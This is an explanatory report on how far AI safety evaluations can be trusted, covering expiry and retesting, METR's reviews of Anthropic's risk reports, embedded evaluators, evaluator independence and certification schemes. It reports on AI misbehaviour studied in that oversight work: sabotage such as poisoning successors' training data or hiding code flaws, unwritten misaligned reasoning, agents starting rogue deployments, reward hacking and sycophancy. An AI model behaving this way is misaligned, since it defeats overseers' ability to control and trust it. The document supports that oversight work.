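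Forecasts of hacking ability did worse. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. A model limited to one-hour tasks would be followed a year later by one that could complete 2.8-hour tasks at the first rate, or 5.9-hour tasks at the second. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either estimate implied. Even the revised figure depended on the token limit used in the tests. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

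Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the surprise over Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Based on the trend, this April 2026 model's level of ability would have been expected around November.

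Epoch AI could not tell how large the practical advance in finding flaws was. Models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

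The trend line was therefore off by seven months for one ability, and nobody had a good enough measure of the other to check a forecast. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, disputes that the model broke the trend after accounting for the time elapsed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but he considers that renewed ability effectively a break in itself. A trend continues only while its causes do, and a forecaster can't tell from past scores alone that a cause is about to change. Still, anyone who planned for better hacking models by November was much better prepared in April than someone who assumed models would stay the same.

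### Why past results need another premise

Reynolds explains the underlying problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't examine it before then and it is blue. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

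The hospital's 520 replies are consistent with both "the chatbot gives safe advice" and "the chatbot gives safe advice until the April update". Testing another 5,000 prompts in March would not distinguish between the two claims. To favor the first, the hospital must assume that April will resemble March in the ways that matter, and no result from March can establish that. February's results held in March, but that is also a past result, and using it to predict April requires the same assumption.

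People accept such premises all the time, and usually they should. The vendor can check parts of this one by confirming in April that the weights and leaflets are the same files as in March, and by comparing April's questions with the ones it tested. Reynolds asks evaluators to state what they assume will stay the same, so that others know what to check.

### Expiry dates and triggers for retesting

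An expiry date forces someone to recheck an evaluation result even if nobody has noticed a change. Gilda and Gilda suggest that ratings by crowd workers might stay valid for weeks, controlled studies with human judges for months, and mathematical proofs indefinitely. After its expiry date, a score would count as uncertain, though not disproved. They have not measured how fast results decay, so the length of each period is a judgement.

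They also consider the objection that teams will rerun an old test just to renew its date, and reply that repeating a weak kind of test never makes it a strong one. That is true, but a team could still keep a weak result looking current for years. If the hospital repeats its 520 prompts every six months, it will learn whether the chatbot still handles those prompts, but not how it handles questions patients have started asking since the prompts were written.

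Setting expiry dates on evaluations is a slow way to catch harmful changes. If an evaluation expires after six months, a harmful change made on a random day goes unexamined for three months on average. OpenAI would have released and withdrawn the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before the evaluation expired.

Some events can prompt a retest before any patient is at risk. *Evaluation Cards* recommends that evaluators state in advance which events should make them reconsider a test, such as a change to the model or signs that test answers have leaked into training data. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists the components each piece of evidence depends on, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory. When one of these changes, the register shows which evidence is unaffected, which a person should review and which needs a new test. For example, the hospital would not have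 to repeat its tests on blood thinners because of a new leaflet about wound care.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for qualifying software tools in aviation. Under DO-330, an earlier approval lapses after a change unless the applicant shows that the change makes no relevant difference. The paper contrasts this stricter rule with AI governance documents, under which an approval is permanent by default.

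The strict rule would be expensive for a chatbot that changes every few weeks. The flexible rule requires someone to judge correctly how much a change matters, and OpenAI thought its April update to GPT-4o would be subtle. A change that nobody reports, such as a new jailbreak circulating among attackers, won't trigger a retest under either rule. A retest also detects only the problems it is designed to measure. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before release but did not test for sycophancy.

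### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring after release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after people have encountered them. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day. Despite this quick response, the update was in wide use for a weekend.

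A rarer failure takes longer to notice. Suppose patients ask the hospital's chatbot 1,000 questions a day, and an update raises the rate of dangerous replies from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Nurses review 100 randomly chosen replies a day and raise the alarm if they find five dangerous ones within two weeks. They would have an 83 percent chance of catching the change in the first two weeks, and about a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any two weeks without a change. In the two weeks after the update, the chatbot would give about 70 dangerous replies instead of 14.

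Monitors also have to measure the right thing on the right platforms. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o in the A/B test, so a chart of thumbs-up ratings might have looked favorable. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months before the company found out.

Incident reports come later still, but they let other organisations learn from a failure without suffering it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the July attacks on real people because it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. Since the institute published what happened, any evaluator who runs similar tests can now check for the same thing. OpenAI started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process after the rollback. A vendor that reads these reports can test for both problems before its next update, provided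 that organisations notice their incidents and choose to publish them.

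## How scope, access and independence limit what nonprofit evaluators can claim

A hospital that doubts its vendor's tests can look for an outside evaluator. Outside evaluators usually have no product to sell, and they may see models and documents that the public never does. But they can vouch only for what they examined, and the company they are evaluating often decides how much they see and how much of that they may publish.

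### What the evaluators themselves disclaim

When the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, it wrote that the institute would not designate any AI system as "safe". MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots on a benchmark called AILuminate and cautions that a good grade does not show a chatbot is safe. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, carries a notice that it does not guarantee freedom from risk.

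These notices are accurate. If the hospital's chatbot earned a top grade on AILuminate, the hospital would learn that the chatbot handled the benchmark's hazardous prompts well, but not whether it can recognise a stroke from a patient's description.

METR's disclaimers cover its role as well as its results. It has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees all the leading companies and would warn the public of anything alarming. Under the approach to risk assessment it published in October 2026, METR may tell readers whether a company has redacted a report and whether the findings depend significantly on the redacted information, but not what that information is.

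METR is a useful example because it has assessed many models and usually explains the terms it worked under. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of these assessments as partnerships with the developer. A few, such as those of DeepSeek's models, had no company involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens.

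### Checking a company's argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or hiding flaws in code. It did not cover other dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon.

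METR saw the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic staff and samples of test data. It also questioned key employees and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of facts the argument depended on. The checklist led Anthropic to correct its account of training pressure, meaning how far training might have taught a model to leave revealing thoughts out of its written reasoning. Readers of the public report could not have known to ask about this.

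An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The main remaining disagreement was about the possibility that Opus 4 might reason in a misaligned way without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR considered this possibility unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

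METR also compared the public report with the unredacted one. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction and that the redactions were relatively small. Of the redacted material, only details about the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between models mattered to METR's own assessment. Outsiders can't make this comparison, so it is one of the most useful things a trusted reviewer can do.

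METR mostly relied on evidence that Anthropic supplied, and it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to manipulate the review. Its agreement is therefore good evidence that the argument has no serious flaw if Anthropic answered honestly, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

In May 2026, METR reached a more complicated verdict on Anthropic's February risk report. It had found the report's argument about automated research inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

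METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. But it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the argument covered. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

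The hospital could face the same situation if the vendor called its chatbot safe because a few nurses liked it, and a careful pilot later found no problems. The pilot would give the hospital good reason to trust the chatbot, but no more reason than before to trust the vendor's next survey. Someone who wrote only that "METR agreed with Anthropic" would be right about the risk but would leave out the criticism of how Anthropic had assessed it.

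Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers had not examined whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. METR published one review of the original report and another covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see whether a verdict applies to the company's original text or a corrected one.

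### Four companies in one month

In February 2026, METR began a broader exercise to examine whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

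METR's assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March, concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, so citing the result in December as a description of current models would ignore that forecast. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

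The companies could not veto the report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could redact its own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information.

Companies' right to leave silently creates a problem similar to letting them discard bad leaderboard scores. If a company left whenever its private assessment looked bad, the published report would make the industry seem safer than it was. There is no evidence that any company did this, but readers can't rule it out because nobody has to announce a departure.

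METR disclosed that its need for good working relations with the companies influenced its decision to allow silent exits and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, and a reader can reasonably use them to judge the four companies as a group, but they are a poor basis for ranking the companies against each other.

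### Ten days with a new model

METR's tests before a model's release are much narrower. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone. It still judged, on all the available evidence, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. Upper bounds will probably be hard to set for future models too, since Kinniment and colleagues report that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

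METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it when evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own. Under the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, this evaluation would probably rank low because the evaluator took so much on trust.

METR (2026) then had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It wanted to find out whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

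METR did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that the model was far from able to substitute for its researchers, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

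That statement may well be true, but findings can be consistent with a claim without supporting it much. Suppose METR's tests would produce such findings 90 percent of the time if Anthropic's determination were right, and 60 percent of the time if it were wrong. A reader who was 50 percent confident in the determination should then become only 60 percent confident. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Without them, a reader may conclude that a brief outside test did not contradict Anthropic, if its summary is fair. The test provides no evidence about whether Opus 5.5 would deceive people or sabotage their work.

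An evaluation's publication date can make its findings seem more current than they are. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations in it date from 23 September. METR believed that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. For its broader view, METR referred readers to a newer assessment, which it had based on much more internal information and published four days before the summary.

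### The November assessment and its redactions

In the newer assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

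METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

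METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Saying that Anthropic is moving "twice as fast" therefore doesn't mean that AI alone has doubled its speed.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence in METR's assessment concerned well-defined tasks, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to messier tasks without clear answers. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

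Redaction is the greatest obstacle for outside readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

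Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. But this ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the evidence were clear, almost any competent evaluator would reach the same conclusion from it, so readers would lose little by not seeing it. When the conclusion depends on judgement, other experts might reach a different one, but they can't currently see the redacted evidence to judge for themselves.

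The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

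A factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic was tracking whether AI had doubled its pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect the result was so close.

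### Who can change the text

The terms of METR's work vary considerably, even with one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

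| METR's work | What the company could do to the published text |
| --- | --- |
| Summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR signing off the final version |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently beforehand |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | Redact any part, or veto publication |
| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that this had happened |

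A veto affects what readers can infer even if the company never uses it. If Anthropic had blocked a harsh review, nobody outside would have seen it, so the reviews published under such terms may be milder on average than the reviews METR wrote. A right to redact does less damage as long as the evaluator may disclose that it made redactions, because readers then know that something is missing.

Redaction can also keep evidence from legislatures. After a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the November redactions, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide the unredacted report on the grounds that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and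 called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, recognising the case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. This request answers White's reason well, because competitors would gain nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. Anthropic would need a different objection, such as the risk of a leak. Without a copy, the committee has to rely on METR's judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid by making the evidence public.

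### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within an AI company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before the public can use it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures and controls as well as the model. Apollo Research cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which arose too early in development for a test of the final version to have caught it.

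On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not share all its safety information publicly because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Trusted evaluators would see more and publish their evidence and reasoning. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

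METR's November assessment shows that a promise not to veto reports doesn't settle how much evidence they can include. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The new terms would be a real improvement if "narrow" redactions left most of the key evidence in place, but that won't be clear until the first reports are written entirely under those terms.

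OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The company set rules for their scope, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests of deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). They will have access to a handful of models, select evaluations and many past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and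 will explain how this affected its conclusions.

Transluce keeps editorial control, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one such model. If that model behaves badly, the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public version can't mention the result. A favourable public report would therefore provide no evidence about the internal model.

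Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer placement, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal deployment, but its access will be limited. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the work.

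OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. A short pilot can still expose weak tests, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

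### What independence requires

In September 2026, more than 100 people, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. Under these conditions, evaluators would control their own reports, and no payment would depend on their findings. Companies would admit several evaluation organisations, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Companies could redact reports only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

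OpenAI's pilot with Transluce meets some of these conditions. Transluce takes no payment, can raise concerns directly with the board's safety committee, and may describe its terms publicly. But it doesn't have the access of a privileged employee, and the ban on publishing results about internal models is stricter than the time-limited redactions the letter would allow.

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be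 better. The letter forbids only payment that depends on the findings, so a fixed fee could comply, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed would still have a reason to please the client.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard turns some of these principles into a checklist. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist has serious gaps. The checklist covers whether staff work for the AI company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job there. Scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years (the previous 48 months, for example, at *PNAS*).

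Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman knew of the talks because METR disclosed them in the assessment. The disclosure answers the charge of concealment, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Keeping anyone who is discussing a job with the company off the assessment would remove it.

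AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire will now assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds. A rival's investment might make an evaluator too harsh, so readers can't assume that every conflict of interest favours the company under evaluation.

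Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' incentive to preserve future access, since an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry that the company won't invite it back. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report supports this objection. In it, METR described how the need for good relations affected some of its decisions. The open letter asks for protection against retaliation and for secure funding, but a company could meet both requests and still choose a friendlier evaluator next time.

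*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticises METR's independence more harshly. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has disclosed, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR also accepts free tokens, which are worth money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suggests that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR, but admits that this is a guess.

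Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

METR has argued that its work is limited more by companies' willingness to share information than by its own size. That is plausible for a focused question, since two and a half people were enough to discover that Anthropic's public and private estimates differed in tone. The argument is much less convincing for monitoring the whole company, because a team of six is obviously too small to do that.

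METR's record is the best evidence that it can criticise Anthropic. METR rejected the argument in the February report, judged that the July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and reported that the company had redacted most of the key evidence. An evaluator that simply served Anthropic's interests would have done none of this. But readers can't tell from this record which criticisms METR softened or left out, and the record doesn't give METR any authority.

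Readers can allow for these ties when they weigh a finding. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has little reason to invent a problem, so its criticism deserves more trust than its praise. METR's social ties were no reason to doubt its judgment that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but readers have more reason to want a second opinion from people without those ties when METR agrees that a risk is low.

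### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent evaluator with full access can still only report a problem if nobody is obliged to fix it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined how AI companies respond to evaluation findings. It collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models, of which 211 were adverse results that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

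Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding.

Outsiders can confirm that a company acted on a serious finding in only 25 of the 179 cases. The study measures what the public can verify, so companies did not necessarily ignore the other 86 percent. A developer might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. Some problems may also have disappeared when a new model replaced the old one.

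The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action followed in only one case. Their data end in August 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their embedded evaluators, so the study can't show whether closer access leads to more fixes. Embedded evaluators could at least check whether a company had quietly fixed a problem, provided they are allowed to publish the answer.

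The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair and follow-up. The hospital could write a small version of these mechanisms into its contract. It could require the vendor to answer every serious finding in writing within 30 days, let the outside evaluator test the fix, and switch off the affected feature if the vendor missed the deadline.

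## What a limited certificate can cover

A contract protects only the hospital that negotiated it. Other hospitals would get more use from a certificate that an outside body issues once and everyone can read. It couldn't guarantee that the chatbot is safe, but people rely on certificates in other fields that don't guarantee safety either.

### Aircraft, medicines and kettles

Aviation regulators certify airliners knowing that some will crash. They allow designs in which certain system failures would destroy the aircraft, provided the manufacturer shows that each failure is extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. Drug regulators approve a medicine for a stated condition and dose, often after trials with no more than a few thousand people. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, then by the rule of three it could still affect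 up to 1,000 in a million patients. Regulators approve such drugs anyway, require a label that gives the known limits, and collect reports of harm afterwards. A laboratory certifies a kettle by testing a few samples against a published electrical standard, without promising that no kettle will ever give anyone a shock.

These certificates are useful because a manufacturer whose product fails must fix it or lose the sale, and buyers benefit from laboratory tests they could never afford themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US advocacy group, similarly argues that assessing an AI system against defined standards can motivate voluntary fixes, trigger required ones or decide whether the product reaches the market.

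AI lacks some of the conditions that make older certificates work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power depends on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Engineers can list the ways a valve might jam, and its design stays the same after they test it. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and often have no agreed right answers to test it against. A company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

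The institutions that assess AI are also less developed than those in aviation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes the field of outside assessors as relatively new, with few organisations and changing methods. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that finding the best safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". An AI certifier may have to design new tests without the decades of accident investigations that an aircraft certifier can draw on.

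These gaps are smaller for a narrow product. The hospital's vendor can freeze the model, limit it to questions about medicines and symptoms, and ask clinicians how such advice usually goes wrong. A general-purpose model with millions of users is much harder to certify because nobody can list all its uses.

### A process, a product or a claim

ISO/IEC 42001, which the two standards bodies published in 2023, covers a company's management process. To get a certificate, a company has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems, and keep reviewing how well this works. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year. The standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous replies, and a company with a reasonable process can still miss something important. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, but it still overlooked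 the contractor platforms where its biological weapons filters were off. A 42001 certificate would give the hospital some evidence that the vendor will handle incidents properly, but almost none about whether the chatbot recognises a stroke.

The EU AI Act comes closer to certifying a product for a stated use. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which is also used on other products, such as toys and electrical appliances.

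Who checks a system depends on its use. For most uses on the Act's own list, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess themselves, so ISO/IEC would call the result a declaration, not a certification. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. So does AI in products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. In the EU, the hospital's chatbot would probably fall into this last group if its vendor intended it to inform treatment decisions.

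A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for uses on the Act's list and up to five for AI in regulated products. A four-year certificate expiring now would date from December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. That helps only if the provider recognises the change as substantial, and OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle. Commercial schemes can move faster. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. (Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance.)

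As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply its high-risk rules to listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. A vendor should check the amended text before relying on either timetable.

The Act provides no certification for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers must document these models, and they must also evaluate the most capable ones and reduce serious risks. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the Code of Practice specifies when these assessments must be independent. Even an independent assessment is not a certificate, so a chatbot could carry a CE mark while the model inside it has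 no certificate.

An outside body can also certify that a developer's own claims are true. Illinois will require something close to this from January 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a law signed in July will require developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The trade association NetChoice (2026) objected that auditors couldn't measure undefined terms in the bill, such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". That is a good reason to define the terms but a weak reason to have no audits, because many claims are easy to check. If a company claimed that its filters ran on every platform, an auditor could ask for a list of platforms and test the filters on each one.

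### How hard the auditor looked

Two auditors can confirm the same claim after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | One system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The claims about this system hold if the company was honest |
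| AAL-2 | More non-public information and the company's wider practices, relying less on its statements | The conclusions also cover risks across the company, but still require some trust |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | The conclusions are broader and firmer, but deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, checked continuously with methods that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything material |

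Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors may need to interview staff and have access to the model's internals, training processes and records of computing power. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

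A higher level means that the audit was more thorough, not that the company is safer. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor, and a buyer would have more reason to believe that conclusion than an AAL-1 audit's conclusion that they are good. A certificate should therefore report the level and the finding separately.

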